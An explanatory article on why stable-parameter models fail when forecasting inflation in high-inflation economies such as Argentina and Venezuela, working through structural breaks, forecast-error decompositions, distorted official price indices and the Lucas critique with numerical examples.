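# Forecasting inflation in high-inflation economies: structural breaks, policy regime changes and the limits of stable-parameter models

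## How inflation is measured, forecast and scored

Inflation forecasters predict how fast consumer prices will rise over the coming months or years. Central banks depend on these forecasts because a change in interest rates takes many months to affect prices. Anyone who signs a wage agreement, lease or loan in money terms also makes an inflation forecast, if only tacitly. Most statistical forecasts come from stable-parameter models, in which the forecaster estimates the coefficients once on past data and assumes they will hold over the forecast period. That assumption often fails in economies with high or volatile inflation, because average inflation, the conduct of policy and the response of prices to the exchange rate can all change within a year or two.

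### Monthly, annualised and twelve-month rates

The raw material is a consumer price index (CPI). Every month a statistical office records the prices of a basket of goods and services, weights each price by its share in household spending, and expresses the result relative to a base period. Three rates of inflation follow from the index. With P(t) for its value in month t, they are:

- monthly inflation: 100 × [P(t) / P(t−1) − 1]
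- annualised inflation: 100 × [(P(t) / P(t−1))^12 − 1]
- twelve-month inflation: 100 × [P(t) / P(t−12) − 1]

The annualised rate is the inflation rate over a full year if prices kept rising at the latest month's pace. Monthly rates compound because each rise applies to prices that have already risen. At 2% a month, prices are multiplied by 1.02 twelve times, which gives 1.268, or about 27% a year. At 10% a month, the factor is 3.138, so the annualised rate is about 214%, whereas adding the monthly rates would give 120%.

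Annualised and twelve-month rates can differ widely when inflation is changing. Argentine prices rose 2.2% in October 2026 and 33.1% over twelve months, according to figures from INDEC, the national statistics institute, reported in Página|12's *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2% según el INDEC* (2026). The October figure annualises to just under 30%, so prices were rising a little more slowly than over the year as a whole. The gap is much wider in Venezuela. The central bank put monthly inflation at 8.4% in September 2026, according to Confirmado's *Inflación de septiembre en Venezuela se ubicó en 8,4 %, según el BCV* (2026). That annualises to about 163%, while the twelve-month rate in the autumn was above 450%.

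Inflation for a calendar year can also be measured in two ways. Argentina's inflation in 2025 was 31.5% in Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* and 41.9% in Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), which draws on the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Both are correct. The lower figure compares prices in December 2025 with those in December 2024, while the higher one compares the average price level of 2025 with that of 2024, and so includes much of the price rise during 2024. A forecast of "inflation in 2026" means little unless the forecaster specifies which measure it uses.

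### What counts as high

Economists have no agreed threshold for high inflation. They usually reserve "hyperinflation" for price rises of more than 50% a month, a threshold that Phillip Cagan proposed in 1956 and that compounds to nearly 13,000% a year. Below that, the definition of high inflation depends on the purpose. In a study of 14 emerging economies, *New Perspectives on Forecasting Inflation in Emerging Market Economies*, Duncan and Martínez-García (2018) treated anything above the sample's median, about 5% a year, as a high-inflation state. Journalists and international bodies tend to set the threshold much higher.

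Zalazar (2026), in *Siete países en el mundo tienen una inflación superior al 20% anual*, counted seven countries with annual inflation above 20% in November 2026. Official twelve-month rates were 87.9% in Iran (for July), 33.1% in Argentina, 29.8% in Turkey and 28.4% in Cuba (for September), and Venezuela's was far higher. South Sudan and Sudan had only IMF estimates, of 56% and 41.3%; South Sudan had last published a figure in May 2025. Among the 115 countries with up-to-date statistics, only Venezuela, Argentina and Turkey exceeded 20%.

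Somewhat more countries are above 20% in projections of annual average inflation. In June The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, published projections that also had Yemen, Malawi, Haiti and Bolivia above 20%, and Venezuela at 387.4%. By October the IMF projected 467.9% for Venezuela, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Inflation to Hit 467% This Year, IMF Says* (2026). In the same round, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected 32.5% for Argentina and 31.2% for Turkey.

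### Three linear models

The simplest of the standard models is the autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own past. With π(t) for inflation in period t and two past values, or lags, it reads:

π(t+1) = a + b₁π(t) + b₂π(t−1) + error

The letters a, b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients, and the error is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Estimating the coefficients means finding the values that make the equation fit past data best. The usual method is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the fitted and actual figures.

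Suppose such a model has one lag, and estimation on monthly data gives a = 0.5 and b₁ = 0.75. After a month of 6% inflation, the forecast for the next month is 0.5 + 0.75 × 6 = 5%, then 4.25%, then about 3.7%, and so on down towards 2%. This limit, a / (1 − b₁), is the model's equilibrium mean. The forecasts converge to it even if the economy has changed and inflation no longer returns to that level.

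A vector autoregression (VAR) applies the same idea to several variables at once. Each variable has its own equation, and the past values of all of them appear in every equation. For inflation and the rate of currency depreciation, d, with one lag:

π(t+1) = a₁ + b₁₁π(t) + b₁₂d(t) + error
d(t+1) = a₂ + b₂₁π(t) + b₂₂d(t) + error

A vector autoregression (VAR) allows depreciation to feed inflation and inflation to feed depreciation, without the forecaster deciding beforehand which effect matters more. But it requires many coefficients. Duncan and Martínez-García used a VAR with inflation, industrial production, the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for differences in price levels) and commodity prices. With two lags of each variable, this model has 36 coefficients, and the first estimation period had only 81 quarters. They therefore used a Bayesian version, which starts by assuming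 that each variable mostly repeats its last value and departs from that assumption only as far as the data support.

The Phillips curve brings in some economics. In its original form it links inflation to unemployment: when labour and factories are fully employed, wages and prices rise faster. Forecasters add whatever else they think moves prices. The version that Duncan and Martínez-García tested has the following form, shown here with only one lag of each variable:

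π(t+1) = a + bπ(t) + c·y(t) + k·e(t) + m·p(t) + error

Here y is the growth of industrial production, a proxy for demand, e is the change in the real exchange rate, and p is the change in commodity prices. A positive c means that inflation tends to rise after production has grown quickly. Unlike the VAR, this single equation does not forecast production or the exchange rate. To forecast inflation a year ahead, the forecaster either needs separate predictions for them or, as Duncan and Martínez-García did, estimates a second equation that predicts inflation four quarters ahead directly from today's values.

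These coefficients summarise how an economy behaved under a particular policy regime. A policy regime is the rule, explicit or not, by which a government sets money, interest rates, the budget or the exchange rate. Under a fixed exchange rate, the central bank buys and sells foreign currency at one announced price. Under a crawling peg, it changes that price in small steps, often on a schedule published in advance. Under a float, the market sets the price, although many central banks still intervene sometimes. A central bank with a money target limits the growth of the money supply and accepts the interest rates that result. One with an inflation target announces the inflation rate it wants and adjusts its interest rate to reach it. Most of the 14 economies in the Duncan and Martínez-García sample adopted inflation targets between 1980 and 2016, so a single equation fitted to the whole period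 for one of these economies averages over at least two regimes.

### Testing a forecast

A model with enough coefficients can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. Forecasters therefore test models out of sample, on data not used to estimate them. Duncan and Martínez-García first estimated each model on data from 1980 to mid-2000 and forecast the third quarter of 2000. They then added that quarter to the data, re-estimated the model and forecast the next quarter, repeating the process to the end of 2016. They did the same for forecasts four, eight and twelve quarters ahead. Economists call such a test "pseudo" out-of-sample because the researcher already knows the actual inflation figures, which may have influenced the choice of models.

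The usual score is the root mean squared prediction error (RMSPE). For n forecasts it is:

RMSPE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (actual − forecast)² ]

The RMSPE is in percentage points of inflation, and lower is better. An RMSPE of 3 points would be very poor in Chile but very good in Venezuela, so researchers compare models within a country by dividing one model's RMSPE by another's. A ratio of 0.8 means that the model in the numerator had an RMSPE 20% smaller. In the Duncan and Martínez-García study, the numerator is the RMSPE of the benchmark, a forecast that inflation will equal its average over the last four quarters. Many other studies put the benchmark in the denominator, so a ratio below 1 favors the competing model instead.

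A ratio below one may also be due to chance. The Diebold–Mariano test is a standard way to check whether the average gap between the two models' squared errors is large compared with how much that gap varies over time. Duncan and Martínez-García added a cruder measure, the share of quarters in which a model correctly predicted whether inflation would rise or fall, which would be about one half for random guesses.

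### How one month can decide the result

Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight. This is mostly harmless when inflation is low and steady, but in a high-inflation country a single month can decide which model scores better. For example, prices might rise 2% a month for eleven months of a year and 30% in the other, perhaps after a devaluation. If model A forecasts 2% every month and model B forecasts 10%, A is exactly right in eleven months, while B misses by at least 8 percentage points every month.

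The outcome depends on the units. The middle column below uses annualised rates, which convert monthly inflation of 2%, 10% and 30% to 27%, 214% and 2,230%. The right-hand column uses annualised logarithmic rates, 1,200 × ln[P(t) / P(t−1)], which convert the same monthly figures to 24, 114 and 315.

| | Annualised rate | Annualised log rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: error in each calm month | 0 | 0 |
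| Model A: error in the extreme month | 2,203 | 291 |
| **Model A: RMSPE** | **636** | **84** |
| Model B: error in each calm month | 187 | 91 |
| Model B: error in the extreme month | 2,016 | 200 |
| **Model B: RMSPE** | **609** | **104** |
| Ratio, A to B | 1.04 | 0.81 |

B scores better than A on ordinary annualised rates. Its error is 187 points larger than A's in eleven months and 187 points smaller in one, but that one month outweighs the rest because the squares of 2,203 and 2,016 are so far apart. Taking logarithms compresses the extreme month, and A then scores clearly better. Neither ranking is wrong in itself, since an importer whom a single devaluation could bankrupt may reasonably care more about the extreme month than a shopkeeper who reprices every week. But if a study reports only one ranking, readers can't choose the one that suits their purpose.

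Logarithmic rates are also convenient because twelve monthly log rates sum exactly to the twelve-month log rate. However, they understate large price increases if read as percentages. When prices double, the log rate is about 69, while the percentage increase is 100.

The choice of units also affects the results. When Duncan and Martínez-García repeated their comparison with log rates, the rivals of the four-quarter average generally gained ground, most visibly on year-over-year inflation, though the average kept its lead at horizons of a year or more. For Peru, the only country in the sample with a hyperinflation, most rival models did so badly that the ratios were "minuscule". Peru's hyperinflation had ended in 1990, a decade before the first test forecast, so it cannot have entered the scores directly. It more likely affected them through the estimation. Least squares squares the errors,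 so a few quarters with annualised rates in the thousands will have determined the coefficients that the models then applied to a country with single-digit inflation. The one exception was a model that lets its coefficients drift over time, which fits this explanation.

The same difficulty arises when statisticians combine inflation rates across countries. UN DESA (2026), the United Nations' economic department, leaves Argentina, Sudan and Venezuela out of its global inflation figures because rates above 100% would distort the overall trend. This is sensible for a chart of the world economy, but it removes the cases that are hardest to forecast.

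### When the index itself is unreliable

Every score described so far treats the published index as correct. In January 2007 Argentina's government took direct control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and dismissed the people responsible for the CPI. Until 2015 the institute published inflation figures that few economists believed. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, measured the distortion independently. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product on sale on the website of the country's largest supermarket chain. He combined these prices with the official weights and compared the result with the same categories of the official index.

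Argentina's online price index rose by more than 100% over the period, while the official index rose by 35%. Average annual inflation was 20.14% online and 8.38% in the official data. The online prices came from a single chain in Buenos Aires, whose products covered just under half of the CPI basket, but Cavallo's other comparisons support the result. The same method came close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Chile, for example, the averages were 3.00% online and 3.19% official. Within Argentina, prices from a second, very different retailer gave similar results, and an online copy of the government's basic food basket rose 91%, against an official 31%.

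The form of the distortion matters as much to forecasters as its size. Cavallo found that official inflation rose and fell in step with online inflation, at roughly a third of its level. A model fitted to the official series could therefore have had a low RMSPE on that series and still been useless for wage bargaining. The government itself raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012. In any series that runs through January 2007, a change in the statistical office also looks just like a change in how prices behave.

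The IMF reprimanded Argentina in 2013 for under-reporting inflation (Reuters, *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling*, 2026). A newer dispute concerns the weights in Argentina's CPI, which still uses a basket from 2004. That basket gives heavy weight to cigarettes, newspapers, DVDs and landline phones, and too little to electricity and health care (Fortune, 2026). INDEC had planned to switch in February 2026 to weights from a 2017–18 household survey. On 2 February its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned, and the economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the change until disinflation "is consolidated" (MercoPress, 2026). The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called the delay government interference in official statistics.

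Outdated weights distort measured inflation when relative prices change. Suppose services rise 50% in a year and goods 25%. Inflation is 32.5% if services have a weight of 30%, and just over 36% if they have a weight of 45%. Argentina's newer basket gives more weight to services and less to food, and the government had been cutting the subsidies that kept utility bills low.

Even so, early estimates of the effect were small. According to El Cronista, Caputo said the new basket would have lowered January's monthly rate by 0.1 percentage points, while the consultancy Equilibra expected it to add 0.2 points in a month of large tariff increases. Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported that the government expected a "very low" impact. But small monthly gaps add up over a year if they are in the same direction. By October, Núñez (2026), in *Inflación*, put annual inflation at 36.2% with a basket updated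 to 2026, compared with an official 33.4%. A forecast that matched the official figure exactly would have been 2.8 points too low on that measure.

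## Structural breaks and the changes that ruin a forecast

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates the data. Stable-parameter models rest on the assumption that these parameters stay constant, which econometricians call structural stability. Some breaks make a model's forecasts consistently too high or consistently too low. Others leave the average error at zero, so a forecaster may never notice them.

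### Four kinds of break

Suppose monthly inflation depends on its own last value and on d, the percentage by which the currency depreciates in the month:

π(t) = a + ρπ(t−1) + k·d(t) + ε(t)

Here ρ measures persistence, the share of one month's inflation that carries over into the next. The coefficient k is the effect of depreciation, and ε is a random shock that averages zero. If depreciation averages D, inflation settles around the equilibrium mean:

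μ = (a + kD) / (1 − ρ)

With a = 0.2, ρ = 0.6, k = 0.3 and D = 2, the equilibrium mean is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2% a month. Four things can then change:

- the equilibrium mean μ, in which case the break is a location shift
- persistence, ρ
- the effect of a predictor, here k
- the variance of the shocks, ε

A change in ρ or k can also shift the equilibrium mean μ, which depends on both. If unions began to tie wages to past inflation and ρ rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the equilibrium mean would double to 4% even if a, k and D stayed the same. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this an induced shift. A direct shift occurs while persistence is constant.

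Economists have found all four kinds in real data. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, list studies in which the Phillips curve flattened and central banks changed how they respond to inflation, and note that most macroeconomic series became less variable after 1984. Several parameters often change together. *sysbreak* (2026) uses its software package for dating breaks on inflation in Canada, the United Kingdom, the euro area and the United States. The tests find two breaks if only the coefficients may change, and three if the variances may also change on the same dates. One of the three breaks came in 1983, when inflation became both lower and steadier in all four economies.

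Whether a change counts as a break also depends on the model (Clements and Hendry, 2010, *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*). *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, by Hendry and Mizon, describes a good example from British money demand. After a change in the law in 1984, banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and within about six quarters the rate rose from zero to near the market rate of about 12%. Large sums moved into these accounts. Models that measured the cost of holding money by the market rate alone forecast badly for years, while models that used the gap between the market rate and the rate on the accounts continued to forecast well with the same coefficients.

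### Drift and outliers

Parameters can also drift a little each month. An equilibrium mean that rises by 0.1 percentage points a month takes 40 months to go from 2% to 6%. By then the old model is as wrong as it would be after a sudden jump, but its errors have grown slowly, so a forecaster who keeps re-estimating on recent data has had time to adjust.

An outlier is an extreme observation that leaves the parameters unchanged. In its first month it looks like a break, but the forecaster should disregard an outlier, whereas after a break the new figure is the best guide available. One episode can contain both. Argentina abandoned its fixed exchange rate in January 2002, and monthly inflation peaked at 10% in April. D'Amato and Garegnani (2013), in *How Persistent is Inflation in Argentina?*, estimate that monthly inflation averaged close to zero under the fixed rate, about 3.6% during the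 crisis and about 0.5% afterwards. The crisis months were a temporary spike, but the move from roughly zero to 0.5% was a location shift.

Temporary events can last for months, and they can lower inflation as well as raise it. Between 1986 and 1991 Brazilian governments tried five "shock plans" against inflation, mostly built on price freezes. Cati, Garcia and Perron (1999), in *Unit Roots in the Presence of Abrupt Governmental Interventions*, found that each plan's effect lasted three to eight months. The plan with the largest effect, in March 1990, cut monthly inflation by 75 percentage points within two months. Each time, inflation then climbed back to its old path. In standard tests, these recoveries looked like evidence that inflation returns to its trend after a shock, so inflation appeared less persistent in the near-hyperinflation of the 1980s than in the moderate inflation of the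 1970s. That result disappeared when Cati and her co-authors corrected the tests for the plans.

### The error after a location shift

The damage from a location shift is easy to calculate. Leave depreciation aside and write the equation in terms of its mean:

π(t) = μ + ρ × [π(t−1) − μ] + ε(t)

Each month, apart from new shocks, the gap between inflation and its mean shrinks to ρ times its previous size. After h months it is ρ^h times the original gap, so the forecast made in month T is:

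forecast for month T+h = μ + ρ^h × [π(T) − μ]

Now suppose the mean jumps to μ* immediately after month T, while ρ stays the same. Inflation then follows:

π(T+h) = μ* + ρ^h × [π(T) − μ*] + the effect of later shocks

Subtract the forecast from the outcome. The terms in π(T) cancel and the later shocks average zero, which leaves:

expected error at horizon h = (1 − ρ^h)(μ* − μ)

If ρ = 0.6 and the mean moves from 2% to 6% a month, the expected error is 1.6 percentage points one month ahead, 2.6 at two months and 3.1 at three. It approaches the full 4-point shift as the horizon lengthens.

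Current inflation does not appear in the formula, so the old model does no better once inflation has visibly risen. Three months after the break, inflation has reached about 5.1%, but the model still has a mean of 2% and predicts a fall to 2.7% over the next three months. Inflation will actually rise to about 5.8%. Hendry (2008) writes in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* that such models "equilibrium correct, but do not error correct between equilibria". The last-value forecast does not use an equilibrium mean. If made at the break, it misses by the same 3.1 points, but the error of each later month's forecast is 0.6 times that of the month before.

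| Months since the break | Expected inflation (%) | Expected inflation three months later (%) | Error of the old model (points) | Error of the last-value forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

These are average errors. The last-value forecast is also noisier than the model's, because it carries each month's random shock forward in full. With ρ = 0.6 and no break, its RMSPE three months ahead is 28% higher than the model's. Three months after a break, its RMSPE is lower only if the shift exceeds about one standard deviation of monthly inflation around its mean.

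Re-estimating the old model helps only slowly. After a year at the new mean, a 20-year sample contains 12 months from the new regime and 228 from the old, so the average is still only 2.2%. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) attributes the failure to forecast American inflation in 2021 to this imbalance. Monthly inflation averaged 6.9% at an annual rate that year. A simple model estimated on data since 1960 predicted about 3.5%, and forecasts in the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters averaged 3.9%, even though the forecasters could revise them each quarter. In December 2020 the latest data still came from the old regime, so a method that adjusts to its own recent errors had no errors from the new regime to use.

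How long a structural break reduces a forecast's accuracy depends on how the method uses past data. *SynForecast* (2026) tests this on simulated monthly series of 12 years each, adding one level shift of three standard deviations to otherwise identical data. A forecast that repeats the figure from the same month a year earlier is less accurate only if the shift falls within the last year. A neural network that uses the latest 18 months loses much of its accuracy if the shift falls within that window, but hardly any if it came earlier. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, loses only a little accuracy once the shift is six months old.

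### Where forecast errors come from

The formula above assumes that the forecaster knows ρ and the old mean exactly. In practice the forecaster has to estimate both, often from data that already contain a break. In 1998 Clements and Hendry drew up a taxonomy that splits the forecast error into its possible sources, and Castle, Doornik and Hendry revised it to cover breaks that happened some time before the forecast.

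In their version, persistence and the mean are ρ and μ before the break and ρ* and μ* after it. The forecaster ignores the break and estimates a single pair of values, ρ̂ and μ̂, from the whole sample. The averages of these estimates over many samples are r and m, which generally match neither the old values nor the new ones. E[π(T)] is the expected inflation rate in the month of the forecast.

| Source of error | Term | Average |
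|---|---|---|
| Change in persistence | (ρ*^h − ρ^h)(π(T) − E[π(T)]) | Zero |
| Change in the equilibrium mean | (1 − r^h)(μ* − μ) | Not zero |
| Model's persistence wrong for the old regime | (ρ^h − r^h)(π(T) − E[π(T)]) | Zero |
| Model's mean wrong for the old regime | (1 − ρ̂^h)(μ − m) | Not zero |
| Sampling error in persistence | (r^h − ρ̂^h)(π(T) − μ) | Zero |
| Sampling error in the mean | (1 − ρ*^h)(m − μ̂) | Zero |
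| Inflation not yet at its new mean | (ρ*^h − r^h)(E[π(T)] − μ*) | Not zero |
| Interaction of the sampling errors | (ρ*^h − ρ̂^h)(m − μ̂) | Near zero in long samples |
| New shocks | Sum of later shocks, weighted by powers of ρ* | Zero |

All three terms that do not average zero involve a gap between two means. The first is the location shift. The second arises because the model's mean is a blend of the old and the new. The third arises because inflation may still be moving towards the new mean when the forecast is made, and the model has the wrong speed of adjustment. All three vanish if the mean has never moved, even if persistence has changed and the intercept has changed with it to keep the mean constant. If only persistence changes, the mean moves, and that causes systematic errors.

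This explains why a wrong model need not suffer forecast failure, meaning errors much larger or more one-sided than its past fit implied. Suppose a forecaster leaves depreciation out of the equation at the start of this section. Depreciation adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points to inflation in an average month, and the estimated intercept absorbs that amount. Variation around the average goes into the errors in both the estimation and forecast periods. The model is less accurate than one that includes depreciation, but its forecast errors are no larger than its past fit implied. According to Hendry and Mizon, inaccurate data do no more harm than this if the inaccuracy stays the same.

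Omitting depreciation becomes a serious problem when its average rate changes. If that rate rises from 2% to 7.3% a month, the equilibrium mean of inflation rises from 2% to 6%. The model without depreciation then produces the errors in the earlier table, even though a, ρ and k are unchanged. A model that includes depreciation avoids these errors, provided the forecaster can predict the exchange rate.

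### Why past shifts make inflation look persistent

An unmodelled shift in the estimation sample also distorts the estimate of persistence. Suppose inflation is around 2% for half the sample and around 6% for the other half, but the model allows only one mean, which will be about 4%. Inflation then stays below that mean for years and above it for years. Least squares therefore gives a persistence close to one, because any lower value would imply a monthly pull towards 4% that did not occur.

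The size of the bias follows from the definition of the coefficient, which in a long sample is the covariance between inflation and its previous value divided by the variance of inflation. Let v be the variance of inflation within each regime and Δ the distance between the two means. The gap between regimes adds Δ²/4 to both the covariance and the variance, so:

r ≈ (ρv + Δ²/4) / (v + Δ²/4)

With ρ = 0.6, v = 1 and Δ = 4, estimated persistence is 4.6 / 5 = 0.92. With no gap it would be 0.6. This bias reduces the forecast error. Long after the shift, the three-month forecast from the distorted model misses by (1 − 0.92³) × (6 − 4), or about 0.4 points, compared with 3.1 for a model with the correct persistence and the old mean. At r = 1, the model simply forecasts the last observed value.

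D'Amato and Garegnani estimated the persistence of Argentine inflation from 1961 to 2006 at 0.78 with a constant mean and 0.31 with a mean that could change between periods. However, they chose the periods after looking at the data, and a mean flexible enough to follow most large movements will always make the remainder look less persistent. Not all of the persistence was spurious, since they still estimated 0.93 for January 1980 to March 1989 with the changing mean.

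A model that accounts better for past shifts can still produce worse forecasts. Castle and her co-authors estimated a Phillips curve for British wages on annual data from 1862 to 2009. The coefficient on the previous year's price inflation was 0.83 when they ignored breaks and 0.57 when they added level shifts and two outliers. Fit improved, but the RMSPE for 2010–18 rose from 1.9 to 3.4 points. Part of this increase came from the kind of break they had modelled. A change in the response to past inflation described the oil crisis of the 1970s better than a level shift did, and allowing for it lowered the RMSPE to 2.6. That was still higher than when they ignored breaks, although nine forecasts are too few for a firm conclusion.

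### Changes in slopes and variances

Not everyone accepts that location shifts deserve this much attention. Boldea and Hall concentrate on changes in slopes, the coefficients on predictors and past values, and warn that ignoring them leads to wrong policy advice and flawed forecasts. Hendry and Mizon reply that if the overall mean stays the same, a change in a slope does not bias a forecast and only adds to the variance of the errors. In the depreciation example, mean inflation stays at 2% if k rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while a falls from 0.2 to −0.2. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1 point and depreciation has one of 3 points, the standard deviation of the errors for a forecaster who knows the month's depreciation rises from 1 to about 1.17, which is hard to detect against the usual noise.

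The reply holds for the average forecast, but many users want a conditional one. A finance minister may ask what happens to inflation if the currency loses 20% this month. Starting from inflation of 2%, the old equation gives 7.4% and the new one 11%, so the old model would be 3.6 points too low. Hendry and Mizon accept this and say that undetected slope changes could have "disastrous effects" on policy analysis. They conclude that economists should not choose a policy model by its forecasting record.

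Changes in variance affect how much uncertainty a forecaster should report. If the standard deviation of the shocks doubles, an interval meant to contain 90% of outcomes will contain only about 59%, even if the central forecast is right on average.

In a high-inflation economy, a change in exchange-rate pass-through is usually a location shift as well. A slope change leaves mean inflation unchanged if the predictor averages zero, as the depreciation of a stable currency roughly does. But when the currency loses 8% in an average month, a rise in the pass-through coefficient k from 0.3 to 0.5 directly adds 1.6 points to monthly inflation, and persistence then multiplies the effect.

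### How large the shifts are under high inflation

Location shifts are likely to be larger in high-inflation economies because no credible target holds the mean in place, and governments change how they finance deficits or manage the currency more drastically. High persistence also makes the mean more sensitive to small changes in ρ. With ρ at 0.93, as in Argentina in the 1980s, an increase of just 0.02 raises an equilibrium mean of 10% a month to 14%, compared with only 10.3% if ρ starts at 0.3.

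In absolute terms, average inflation has varied far more across regimes in Argentina than in the United States. *Regimes and Underlying Inflation Dynamics* (Castagnino and D'Amato, 2013) compares average monthly inflation across regimes in the two countries between 1960 and 2007. The American averages ranged from 0.13% to 0.47%, and the largest change from one regime to the next was 0.19 percentage points. The Argentine averages ranged from 0.04% to 9.74%, even without the hyperinflation of 1989–90.

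But noise also rises with inflation, and the case for simple, adaptable forecasts depends on how large the shifts in mean inflation are relative to that noise. D'Amato and Garegnani report the mean and standard deviation of monthly inflation in eight periods, from which one can compute each change in the mean as a multiple of the previous period's standard deviation.

| Period in Argentina | Mean (% a month) | Standard deviation (points) | Change in mean ÷ previous standard deviation |
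|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 1961 – May 1975 | 2.2 | 3.1 | – |
| Jun 1975 – May 1976 | 18.1 | 8.0 | +5.2 |
| Jun 1976 – Dec 1979 | 7.8 | 2.3 | −1.3 |
| Jan 1980 – Mar 1989 | 10.3 | 6.1 | +1.1 |
| Apr 1989 – Mar 1990 | 44.3 | 30.0 | +5.5 |
| Apr 1990 – Feb 1991 | 11.4 | 5.1 | −1.1 |
| Mar 1991 – Dec 1992 | 2.1 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| Jan 1993 – Dec 2006 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.8 |

The two surges in inflation, in 1975 and 1989, were more than five times the earlier noise. The other changes were much smaller. A rough comparison for the United States uses the monthly figures that Stevanović gives for 2021, which have a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. The largest American shift would then be about 0.8 standard deviations, or somewhat more if the 1960s were calmer than 2021. So the claim holds clearly for the outbreaks of very high inflation and only weakly for the rest. The table probably overstates the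 support for it, because D'Amato and Garegnani drew the periods around the most extreme episodes. With a formal test, they found only three breaks in the mean. At the first, in November 1974, average inflation rose from 2.1% to 9.5% a month, an increase of about 2.4 times the earlier standard deviation.

High volatility in one episode can also hide a later break. D'Amato and Garegnani first tested data from 1961 to 2006, but the hyperinflation was so volatile that the test did not detect a break when the fixed exchange rate ended. When they applied the same method to 1993–2006 alone, they found a break in the mean in January 2002, the month of the devaluation.

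## Policy regimes and the Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the coefficients in economic models depend partly on how governments conduct policy, so they change when policy does. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is a general reason to expect structural breaks after policy changes such as Argentina's in January 2002. Lucas was criticizing the use of models to choose policies, and economists still disagree about how much his argument matters when models are used only for forecasting.

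### Rules and actions

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote a policy regime as a rule that links what a government does to the state of the economy:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

Here x is the policy variable, such as money growth, y is the state of the economy, λ is the set of fixed parameters of the rule, and η is a random departure from the rule. A government that prints money to cover its deficit follows a rule in this sense, even if it has never announced one.

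An unusual policy action (a large shock η with the policy rule's parameters λ unchanged) can at first look identical to a change of regime (a change in λ). Suppose money growth jumps from 5% to 10% in a month. The government may have printed money to pay for flood relief, in which case money growth will soon fall back. Or it may have lost access to loans, and will have to print money from now on. The two cases call for very different forecasts.

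Lucas did not always distinguish a new policy rule from a new setting of policy under the old rule. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, objected that this confuses the two. A model that includes the interest rate can predict the effect of a higher rate without any change in its coefficients. The objection is fair to that sentence but less fair to the essay as a whole, because Lucas had already defined a policy as a choice of λ, the parameters of the policy rule.

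### How a rule gets into the coefficients

Lucas's first premise is that people act on what they expect policy to do. In one of his examples, a tax credit for investment makes machines cheaper, but if firms expect the credit to end soon, they also have a reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five. He calculated that it would raise the capital stock firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size, assuming a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%.

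An estimated coefficient reflects both people's aims and the policy rule they were responding to. When the rule changes, people who understand the change behave differently, so the coefficient changes even if their aims do not.

A small example shows how this affects inflation. Suppose the central bank lets money growth, g, follow the rule:

g(t) = γ + ρ × [g(t−1) − γ] + e(t)

Average money growth is γ, its persistence is ρ, and e is a random shock. If output is constant and money circulates at a constant speed, prices rise exactly as fast as the money supply, so π(t) = g(t). Substituting π for g gives:

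π(t) = γ + ρ × [π(t−1) − γ] + e(t)

A forecaster who estimates an autoregression on these data will find that the persistence of inflation is ρ, which is a property of the central bank's rule. Now suppose that workers and employers know the rule and set next month's wage rise, w, at the inflation they expect:

w(t+1) = (1 − ρ)γ + ρπ(t)

With γ = 5% a month and ρ = 0.8, this becomes w(t+1) = 1 + 0.8π(t), so wage contracts appear to pass on 80% of past inflation. If the central bank switches to a rule with ρ = 0.2 and the same average, the equation becomes w(t+1) = 4 + 0.2π(t), even though workers want the same thing as before.

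The table shows what happens to forecasts made after a month of 10% inflation, if the forecaster keeps the old equation.

| Months ahead | Forecast from the old equation (%) | Expected inflation if only ρ falls, to 0.2 (%) | Expected inflation if ρ falls to 0.2 and γ to 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

If only persistence changes, forecasts made after months of unusually low inflation will be too low, but the errors will average zero. If average money growth also falls, the new rule produces a location shift, and the forecasts will stay too high.

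The wage equation changes only because people revise their expectations, but the inflation equation would change even if nobody had expectations, because money growth drives prices directly. A change of regime can therefore make forecasts less accurate whether or not people revise their expectations as Lucas assumed.

### Whether people know the rule

Hendry doubts that a change in policy regime alters a model's coefficients through people's expectations. He argues that in an economy that shifts without warning, sensible people learn that elaborate forecasts fail and adopt simple ones that adapt quickly. If workers expect next month's inflation to equal this month's, the wage equation is w(t+1) = π(t) whatever the policy rule. The coefficient stays at one even though the forecasts change with the regime. *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry,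 2017) goes further, arguing that to form correct expectations before an unforeseen shift, people would need to know a probability distribution that does not exist yet.

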